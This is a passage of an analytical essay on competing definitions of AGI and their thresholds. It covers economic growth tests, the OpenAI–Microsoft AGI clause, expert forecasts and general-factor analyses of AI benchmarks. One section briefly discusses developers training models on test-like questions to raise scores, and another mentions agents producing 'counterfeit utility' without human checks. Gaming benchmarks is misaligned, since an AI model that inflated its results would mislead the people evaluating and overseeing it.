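| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and his colleagues found that commits, their main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. They attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch.

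The contrast is slightly exaggerated. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools, which can't release software themselves. The 30% figure for releases comes from two older kinds of tool, autocomplete and agents that work alongside the developer. It is fairer to compare it with the 140% increase in commits from those same tools.

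The gains shrank further when the software reached the public. The number of new apps rose in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may be where much of the benefit lies.

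Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 from the way the gains shrink. Elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another, and it is 0.5 in the harmonic mean. With an elasticity of 0.25 in the worked example, machines would have to make 90% of tasks free to reach 10% growth if workers stayed where they were, or 43% if they moved. An estimate for successive stages of programming may not hold for the whole economy, because consumers who can't easily get more of one product can often buy another.

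No large developed economy was growing at close to Nadella's threshold of 10% in late 2026. The US economy grew 2.8% in 2024, slightly below its average since 1947, which MIT gives as about 3%.

Adoption is growing faster than output. Microsoft has more than 30 million paid subscriptions to its AI assistant for office work, according to Nadella's latest annual letter, as reported in *'Working on reducing the cost of AI-powered services'*. It had already reported over 400 million business subscriptions to its office software in 2024, so most office workers who could have the assistant still don't. Microsoft's revenue rose by 18% to $331.8 billion, an increase of about $51 billion. Growth of 10% in the world economy would add about $10 trillion in a year, roughly 200 times as much. In the same letter, Nadella writes that "Super Intelligence" is already changing how organisations work, although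 by his own formula AGI has not arrived.

### Growth without smarter machines

An economy can also grow at 10% for reasons unrelated to AI. Ireland's GDP rose by about 25% in 2015, mostly because a few multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to their Irish subsidiaries. Profits from worldwide sales then counted as Irish output. Irish statisticians later introduced a modified measure of national income that removes much of this effect.

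China's real economic growth averaged nearly 10% a year for about three decades after 1978, as farmers moved into factories and firms adopted technology that richer countries already had. Nadella's March version of the criterion counts only the developed world, which excludes China. But Japan grew at about 10% a year in the 1960s and joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in the middle of that decade. The US economy grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943 because the government was buying weapons.

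Investment in AI can produce growth before anyone knows whether the AI is useful. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, even if the computers stand idle. US output is about $30 trillion a year, so an extra $300 billion of spending on data centres would add about one percentage point to growth, minus the amount spent on imported chips. The effect lasts only while spending keeps rising, so spending the same amount the following year would add nothing to that year's growth.

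Nadella expects some of this. He told Patel that "there will be overbuild", and when Patel mentioned the railway booms of the Industrial Revolution, he replied that people had lost a lot of money. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) quotes him as saying in January 2026 that the "telltale sign" of a bubble would be if only technology companies were benefiting. His criterion would be better if it also required benefits outside the technology industry, because a hospital or a furniture maker that produces more with the same staff is much better evidence than a construction boom.

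Faulty work could also inflate GDP figures. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that AI agents working without enough human checking could produce "counterfeit utility", output that looks valuable but does damage. Such work would count towards GDP if customers paid for it before they discovered the faults.

These false positives are less of a problem for the developed world as a whole. Ireland is too small to affect the total much, and rich countries together have never sustained 10% growth in peacetime. If they did so for a decade, with the gains spread across many industries, AI would be the most likely explanation, though the growth could still come from a collection of narrow programs.

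### Arriving late, or never

False negatives are the bigger problem, because a machine can become generally intelligent long before growth reaches 10%. Nadella himself gives reasons for such a delay. He told Patel that the hard part of using AI was changing how people work, and compared it to the arrival of spreadsheets and email. Multinational companies used to prepare forecasts by fax and interoffice memo, and the new software made a difference only when staff changed the whole procedure. He also thinks nobody can deploy powerful AI until the law settles who is liable for it.

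Reorganisation can even make productivity appear to fall at first. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose ten of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI. The firm pays the same wages but has fewer people serving customers, and statisticians don't count the new procedures as output. The benefits appear later, when the procedures are in use. American factories began to install electric motors in the late 19th century, but the big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

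Slow adoption can keep growth below the threshold permanently. In the worked example, machines that can do 31% of tasks lift growth to 10% a year if firms adopt them over ten years and workers move. If adoption takes 40 years, the same machines eventually bring society the same benefit, but growth reaches only about 3.9%. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have argued that gradual adoption can be best for society when a technology might do harm that nobody can yet estimate.

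Some benefits would never appear in GDP. If a chatbot gives someone free legal advice that would have cost $300 from a lawyer, that person is better off, but GDP is $300 lower unless they spend the money on something else.

A system that its developer keeps inside a laboratory might have no effect on growth, however capable it is. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a model that customers couldn't buy. Such a model could raise growth through its inventions, but only after somebody turned them into products.

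This makes the criterion useless as a warning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Few economists share that forecast, but a safety official who waited for 10% growth could not know beforehand whether Yudkowsky was right. An investor has less reason to object to the delay, because the investor is worried about money that a company hasn't yet earned.

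## Why experts choose different thresholds

A safety official can't wait for the economic growth figures that would convince an investor, so the two need different definitions of AGI. Experts also compare machines with different people, have different financial interests, and disagree about which human abilities machines still lack.

### Whether most people would pass

Very few people could win a Nobel Prize or discover general relativity. Everybody else has general intelligence too, so neither achievement can be necessary for it.

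Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the best-known case of this kind in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, data science and machine learning. They count children, average adults and Einstein as generally intelligent, at different levels and with different strengths, and want people to judge machines with the same flexibility. A machine would not have to be perfect, master every subject, think as people do or surpass them, because we don't require any of this of one another.

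Johnson's description of the work for the University of California lists three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, so it includes Hassabis's threshold and probably most of what people mean by Nobel-level science. Chen and colleagues think the leading language models had reached the expert tier by early 2026 and were therefore AGI.

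A machine can have general intelligence without winning a Nobel Prize, but gold medals and good conversation may not be enough to show that it does. Success at one task is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He writes that a table pairing every possible input with a good answer could, in principle, pass any written test without being intelligent. Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says the example still proves that good answers and intelligence are different things. However, a real machine is far too small to hold the table, so it must produce its answers in some other way, which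 makes them better evidence of intelligence than his example suggests. Maudlin's stronger point is that we judge other people intelligent partly because we know they have brains like ours. It is therefore not a prejudice to ask a machine for more evidence than we ask of a person.

Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, finds an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later call it anthropocentric to expect a machine to control a body. Any definition that takes humans as its standard is anthropocentric. They could exclude bodily tasks, as the Google DeepMind levels do, but they would then need a reason for excluding those tasks and not others.

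Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, uses two thresholds. A machine reaches "minimal AGI" when it can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can, and "full AGI" when it can do everything human minds can, including the work of great scientists and composers. According to StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, which summarizes a podcast interview with him, Legg doesn't think human intelligence is the upper limit.

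To check for minimal AGI, Legg would give a machine a wide range of tasks that ordinary people can do. He would then let people search for one it fails. If they searched hard and found nothing, he would accept that the machine was AGI for all practical purposes.

A system with uneven abilities might meet some of the requirements for full AGI before it reaches minimal AGI, even though the names suggest the opposite order. It could prove a famous theorem, which is part of what full AGI requires, and still fail at something most adults find easy. That failure would disqualify it from minimal AGI, because Legg's lower threshold requires little depth but covers the whole range of things that most adults can easily do.

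### What a human brain can do

Hassabis rejects the argument based on ordinary people's abilities because he compares AI with what the human brain can do, not with what a typical person does. He said in February 2026 that his definition had never changed, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

Hassabis had defended the comparison two months earlier against Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's AI chief. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, LeCun had dismissed general intelligence as an illusion. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, then asked in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* whether humans are truly general. If they aren't, the first premise of the argument from ordinary people is false. But Hassabis's standard would also fail, since he takes the human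 brain as proof that general intelligence is possible.

Hassabis replied to LeCun that the brain is general in roughly the way a Turing machine is. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Hassabis thinks a brain could, in theory, learn anything computable, and Musk agreed with him.

Universality in Turing's sense would be far too low a threshold for AGI. A home computer from the 1980s is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory, and nobody thinks it is AGI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out on Daily Nous that Turing applied the idea to computation and might not have extended it to intelligence. A universal machine can imitate any other, but it may be so much slower that we should call it less intelligent.

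Hassabis might instead mean everything that human brains have actually done. This makes the threshold very high, because no single person has done it all. A machine that could match Einstein's physics, Beethoven's music and every other achievement on record would surpass every person who has ever lived, so people have some reason to call this superintelligence.

A better defence of Hassabis's standard is that a company can run one model as thousands of agents, so it may be fairer to compare the model with a population than with a person. About 1.7 billion people were alive in 1907, and as far as we know only one of them got from the thought of a falling man to a new theory of gravity. A single run of a model that fails the Einstein test has therefore done no worse than almost everyone. But if a vast number of varied runs never produced a new concept, the model would lack something that a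 human population has. On this view, Hassabis can use the Einstein test without implying that most people lack general intelligence.

The choice of reference class also explains an exchange that followed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 22 November 2026, Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that Musk cited no model or specific evidence. Both men could be right, because Musk was impressed by a feat that no mathematician had managed and LeCun was comparing AI with teenagers.

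### Thresholds for different purposes

Hassabis wants AGI mainly for science. "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else," he says in a profile quoted by Free Press Journal, and he would apply AGI to physics first. That is a good reason to choose a test about physics. Setting a research goal too high may also do little harm, because a machine that falls short of Einstein may still be very useful.

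A safety official has to act before the evidence is certain. Suppose that p is the probability that a new machine is dangerous. A precaution costs C if the machine turns out to be safe, and doing nothing costs L if it turns out to be dangerous. If the precaution works, it is worth taking when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged,

p > C / (C + L)

If a harm would be 99 times as bad as a needless precaution, an official should act once the probability of that harm passes 1%. An investor who would lose as much by backing a failure as by missing a success should wait until the probability of success is above 50%. The two can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to act as if AGI had arrived.

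Danger also doesn't depend much on breadth. An AI that could break into a power station's computers would be dangerous even if it couldn't write a decent novel, so an official who waited for Nobel-level performance across most fields might act too late.

Forecasts can also be meant to influence people. In May 2026, Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he admitted using some of this urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. That is a reason to pay more attention to his dates than to his metaphors, though it doesn't mean his forecast was insincere.

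A contract has a different problem, because the parties must accept the same answer about whether AGI has been reached, even though they may gain from opposite ones. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft to a judge's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it". The article also raises the question of whether anyone could measure how well a machine does most economically valuable work before companies use it.

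### The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows what happened next through the companies' public statements. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

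The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. This is almost the charter's wording and leaves the same choices open, although the singular "system", read literally, would exclude a bundle of narrow programs.

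By early 2023, Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, so a vague definition of AGI had become a large financial risk. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a financial threshold the previous year. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

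Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports, based on court documents, that Microsoft's plans from early 2023 included a target return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment. This suggests that the threshold protected Microsoft's rights until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay that return.

The dollar figure is less precise than it looks, because the reported wording requires only the ability to generate profits. Nobody can confirm what a new model could earn the way an accountant can confirm what a company has earned, so the companies might have disagreed about this almost as much as about AGI.

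On 28 October 2025, they changed the procedure. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim, according to OpenAI (2025). Verification would have had three main consequences:

- OpenAI would no longer owe Microsoft a share of its revenue, although payments already due could be spread over a longer period.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would lose its exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through an API, the connection that other companies' software uses.
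- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came earlier, so it had much less to lose than under the original terms. It could also now pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, thresholds on computing power would apply, and computing power is far easier to measure than AGI.

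The announcement didn't name the experts or say who would choose them, a problem that *OpenAI has an AGI problem* raised at the time. In February 2026, a joint statement published by Microsoft said that the contractual definition and the process hadn't changed.

Two months later, the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI. Under the amendment of 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause is dead. The panel therefore never had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra, released four months later, was AGI.

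### Interests and arguments

While the payments depended on AGI, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Nadella's demand for 10% growth suited Microsoft, and Brockman's announcement of the "AGI era" would have mattered much more a year earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes the irony that Altman and Nadella both belittled the term while their companies tied billions of dollars to it.

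A person's financial interest in a claim is a good reason not to take their word for it. Readers had only Huang's word that AGI had arrived, for example, and he sells AI processors. But a financial interest is not evidence that a definition is wrong. Nadella's argument that companies shouldn't certify their own achievements would be just as strong if it came from an economist who owned no shares. The objections to his growth target, such as the years that firms may need to reorganise, would also be just as strong if that economist had proposed it.

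The $100 billion threshold can be judged the same way. Apple makes roughly that much profit in a year, mainly from phones and related services, without having built AGI. A company that gave away a generally intelligent machine would make no profit from it. Profit is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for general intelligence, regardless of who proposed the threshold. Johnson reports a similar complaint from Chen and colleagues, who think industry leaders often set standards by profitability instead of intelligence. The criticism is fair if the threshold is meant to define AGI, but the two companies only needed it to divide money between them under their contract.

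It is harder to show that an interest has changed somebody's view. Brockman made his declaration after the clause had ended, but OpenAI had also just released a much stronger model. The timing is consistent with the clause having restrained him and with his having changed his mind on the evidence.

Letting people adjust their own threshold later is a more definite problem. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" at that point. They may do so honestly, but a company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can hardly miss it, whether or not it has money at stake.

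### Abilities that machines may still lack

Experts also tend to include in their definitions whatever they think current machines lack. In an April 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Hassabis named several gaps, including continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning, according to Tom's Guide.

Continual learning means a system keeps learning from experience after its developers finish training it. A new employee can remember a correction for years. A language model can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, but its parameters normally stay the same, so in later conversations it has to find the correction in stored notes. Hassabis told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that the problem "has not been cracked yet".

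Whether continual learning is necessary for AGI depends on the criterion. In the Daily Nous discussion, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that makes it hard to form new memories. He doesn't think a person with such a deficit would lack general intelligence. That seems right, and it supports Chen and colleagues. But somebody with severe amnesia could hardly learn a new job, or develop a theory of gravity over eight years as Einstein did. Anyone who judges AGI by paid work or great discoveries therefore has good reason to treat continual learning as essential.

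Chen and colleagues also reject the objection that models need far more data than children do. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one. This argument works for chess because the rules stay the same. If they changed every two years, the slower player would never become a master. Elisa Freschi, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks the huge difference in data shows that a baby recognises patterns while a language model merely relies on quantity. The difference is good evidence that they learn in different ways, but a model that learns from a lot of text may still have recognised the patterns in it.

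Originality matters most to Hassabis. In February he said that current systems don't generate scientific hypotheses of the calibre of general relativity, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*. Chen and colleagues could agree and still call the systems AGI, because most people don't generate such hypotheses either.

Experts disagree about autonomy in a similar way. Chen and colleagues admit that language models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which they say would count as intelligent even if it only answered when asked. Will Conner rightly finds this answer too brief. He replies that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. An oracle could satisfy Chen and colleagues' definition but would fail OpenAI's, which requires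 autonomy, and Amodei's, which requires a system to work alone for days or weeks.

Hassabis treats elementary mistakes as evidence that a model is not AGI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by contrast, defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argues that even an outstanding system may sometimes fail at something obvious. Such a failure would not, by itself, show that the system lacked general intelligence, though an employer might still refuse to let it run a pharmacy.

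### How far the definition moves the date

The clearest sign that wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which RAND cites. The researchers' forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The survey asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt, so RAND's explanation, that deployment takes time, shouldn't account for much of the gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task in 2047 should be able to do every occupation by then. Different respondents answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that many individuals contradicted themselves. The wording of the questions probably caused much of the gap. Both dates were also much earlier than in the 2022 survey, which gave 2060 and 2164.

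These are historical figures now. More recent forecasts use definitions that vary at least as much.

| Forecaster | When | What has to exist | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI, which can do what people can typically do | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Millions of systems, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner | About 2027, as a scenario |
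| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

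The last two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events in many fields. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that AGI would arrive before 2100, and their median date of 2050 applies only if it does. Combining the two medians gives a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050. The experts would therefore reach a 50% chance only after 2050, even further from Legg's 50% chance by 2028. Hassabis and Amodei attach no probability to their dates, so readers can't tell whether they mean a likely year or merely a plausible one.

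Amodei has given nearly the same date for different definitions. Free Press Journal cites his remark at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by about the beginning of 2028. Being better than almost all humans is a lower standard than being more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He may expect machines to progress from the first standard to the second very quickly, or he may not be choosing his definitions very carefully.

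Hassabis's expected date for AGI came forward by several years in ten months because he changed his mind about AI, while his definition of AGI stayed the same. In December 2025, he thought AGI was five to ten years away. In February, he said five to eight years, according to HotNews.ro. By May he said four years or sooner, which Axios attributes to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical approach. In October he said two to three years. Press reports disagree about some of his earlier figures, but they agree that his estimates got shorter.

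Differences of definition also can't explain why Hassabis and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give dates about two decades apart. His threshold is higher, since a machine with every ability of the human brain, including Einstein's, should easily outperform a good accountant or lawyer, yet his date is earlier. If he is right, the panel's median forecast for the lower threshold is about 20 years too late.

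## Whether one threshold can stand for general intelligence

A forecast of when machines will pass a threshold is a forecast about general intelligence only if the threshold is a good stand-in for it. A good stand-in would meet four demands:

1. Whatever passes is generally intelligent.
2. Whatever is generally intelligent passes.
3. The result comes early enough to be useful.
4. The threshold still works after people start aiming at it.

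The first demand makes the threshold sufficient for general intelligence, and the second makes it necessary. The fourth is difficult because of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. People usually shorten this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, when English hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock would start later.

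Test scores have the same weakness. An AI company will probably train its model on questions similar to the test's if that raises the score more cheaply than improving the model's ability. The harder the company tries to raise the score this way, the less reliably the score measures ability.

### Six cases

The table's first six rows apply the first two demands to particular cases, and the last two rows apply the other demands to each criterion as a whole.

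| Case or demand | Generally intelligent? | Nobel-level across most fields | Einstein-like breakthrough | Growth of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No, one field only | No, it predicts structures and proposes no new principle | No |
| A typical adult | Yes | No | No | Not alone |
| Einstein at 26 | Yes | No, physics only | Special relativity, yes; general relativity, not for another ten years | No |
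| Electricity | No | No | No | No, but only because it spread slowly |
| A brilliant system never released | Yes | Yes, if somebody tests it | Yes, if somebody tests it | No |
| A cheap system as able as an average office worker | Yes, if it can learn new jobs | No | No | Possibly |
| Does the result come in time? | – | Yes, if trials come before release | Yes for a past discovery; perhaps not for a new one | No |
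| Does it survive as a target? | – | Fairly well, if the tasks are varied and secret | Poorly, with one known answer | Fairly well, though heavy spending can raise growth for a while |

The typical adult fails all three criteria. Ordinary people have met only the economic one, and only together, as when a billion people in China, nearly all of them typical, produced growth of almost 10% a year.

In 1905, when he was 26, Einstein wrote the paper on light quanta that later won him a Nobel Prize. He would still have failed Amodei's threshold that year because he was outstanding in only one field. He would also have failed the main version of the Einstein test, which requires general relativity, because he didn't finish that theory until he was 36. He could have passed the Einstein test if the examiners had given him ten years and let him learn new mathematics along the way, but few people would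 wait that long to evaluate an AI model.

A technology with no intelligence might meet the growth criterion if it spread quickly enough. Electricity changed almost every industry, but it fails the criterion because firms took decades to adopt it. The American economy grew at only about 4% a year in the 1920s, when owners were rebuilding their factories around electric motors.

The growth threshold could rank the two machines in the wrong order. In the simple model of growth with weak links, machines must take over about 31% of tasks within ten years to meet the threshold, if the displaced workers all move to other tasks. A cheap system that could do ordinary office work might plausibly manage that, while the system that outperforms every Nobel laureate has no effect on growth because nobody can use it.

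Combining the criteria doesn't help much. If AGI had to meet all three, none of the four generally intelligent cases in the table would qualify, and nobody would know the result until the growth figures were available. If meeting any one were enough, the unreleased system would qualify, and perhaps the office system and Einstein, but the typical adult still would not. This looser rule would also accept everything that any single criterion wrongly accepts, including a narrow program that only searches for theories of gravity.

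### Whether abilities go together

A threshold can fail the first two demands in imaginary cases and still be useful in practice. If the abilities that make up general intelligence nearly always occur together, one impressive ability is good evidence of the others. This is the best argument for a single threshold, and tests on people give it a lot of support.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. He proposed that the tests share a common component, which psychologists call the general factor, or *g*. To estimate it, they look for the weighted total of all the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. Suppose there are K tests, and each pair has the same correlation r, where 0 means that two scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.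 The best total then captures this share of the variation:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If ten tests are uncorrelated, a single factor explains only 10% of the variance in scores. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 55%. For people, the usual range is 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Different sets of tests produce almost the same factor, with correlations above 0.95, and this factor predicts how well people do at school and work.

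Given these correlations, a very high score on one test is fairly strong evidence of above-average performance on others. About one person in 740 scores at least three standard deviations above average on a given test. If scores follow the usual bell curve and the correlation with a second test is 0.5, someone who scores three standard deviations above average on the first test would be expected to score 1.5 above average on the second, with only about a 4% chance of scoring below average.

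Psychologists still disagree about why the scores correlate. The scores may reflect a single underlying capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Different tests may instead draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, or learning one skill in childhood may make it easier to learn others. All three explanations fit the correlations, but most of them concern human brains or childhood development, so they may not apply to machines.

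### A general factor across AI models

Researchers can look for the same factor in machines by treating each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. It also finds a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 when both benchmarks are of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, when they are of different kinds.

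Most studies of language models' test scores find one dominant factor. It captures about half the variation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, 65.6% in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and 75% across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Krakauer reports 90%, though from only 19 models and five benchmarks. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), also found a general factor, along with a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The main exception is a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), according to the *ADELE technical blog*.

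Most of these shares are above the usual range for people, partly because the models were released at different times. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, because the newer ones are better at everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only part of the correlation.

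The benchmarks may also be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets its 75% figure partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure the same thing. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence about abilities that none of them test.

Krakauer thinks the factor is already breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among those released after that, when companies began to offer models that reason at length before they answer. His claim is plausible, but the last figure comes from four models, which he concedes are too few to confirm it.

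He also subtracts the general factor from the five benchmark scores. The ten correlations between the remainders average −0.24, and seven are negative, from which he concludes that the general factor had been hiding trade-offs between specialised abilities. Most of that average follows from the subtraction itself. The factor gives all five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so the remainders must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4. The pairs that stay positively correlated are better evidence of specialisation. They include competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

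### Deep or contingent

Even a strong general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

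Whether a single threshold can stand for general intelligence depends largely on which explanation is right. If the deep explanation is right, a machine that rediscovers relativity will probably be good at tasks nobody has thought of testing, but if the contingent one is right, it will be good only at what its developers worked on.

Epoch's evidence slightly favours the contingent explanation. The benchmark scores also contain a second factor, much weaker than the general one. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic seems to have concentrated on coding and long tasks, and the benefit did not fully spread to mathematics. The second factor is barely distinguishable from chance, and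 Epoch doesn't claim it is conclusive.

Claude was once relatively weak in mathematics but has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have started to work on mathematics, or Claude's mathematics may have improved because its general ability rose. We can't tell which without knowing what Anthropic trained Claude on.

A general factor would not supply a threshold either. Epoch AI scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and the index has no maximum. Anyone who wanted to declare AGI at 170 would need a separate reason for choosing that score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in capability, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130.

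### From one peak to the rest

Correlations between models show how models compare with one another. A model that beats other models at mathematics will probably beat them at coding too, but it may still be worse than a typical adult at both. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If no model can remember what a user told it last month, they all score zero on that ability, and scores that don't vary can't weaken any correlation. The general factor could therefore capture 90% of the variation between models even if they all lacked the same essential part of general intelligence.

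Jaggedness, or uneven ability across tasks, seriously weakens the inference from one peak to general intelligence. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale can correctly rank these people and models on both tests.

OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. The company was surprised that this model did badly on ARC-AGI-3's simple puzzle games. In one of them, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI then turned on two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning between moves and one that condenses its earlier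 work when it gets too long. Its benchmark score tripled, and the model finished all six levels of that game.

Part of the apparent gap therefore came from the test conditions, and other gaps may have similar causes. Still, a mathematician can remember why they made their last move without anyone turning on a setting.

### A profile of ten abilities

An alternative to using one outstanding ability as the threshold is to measure a range of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper has more than 30 authors, including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10%, and an AI must score 100% in total to count as AGI.

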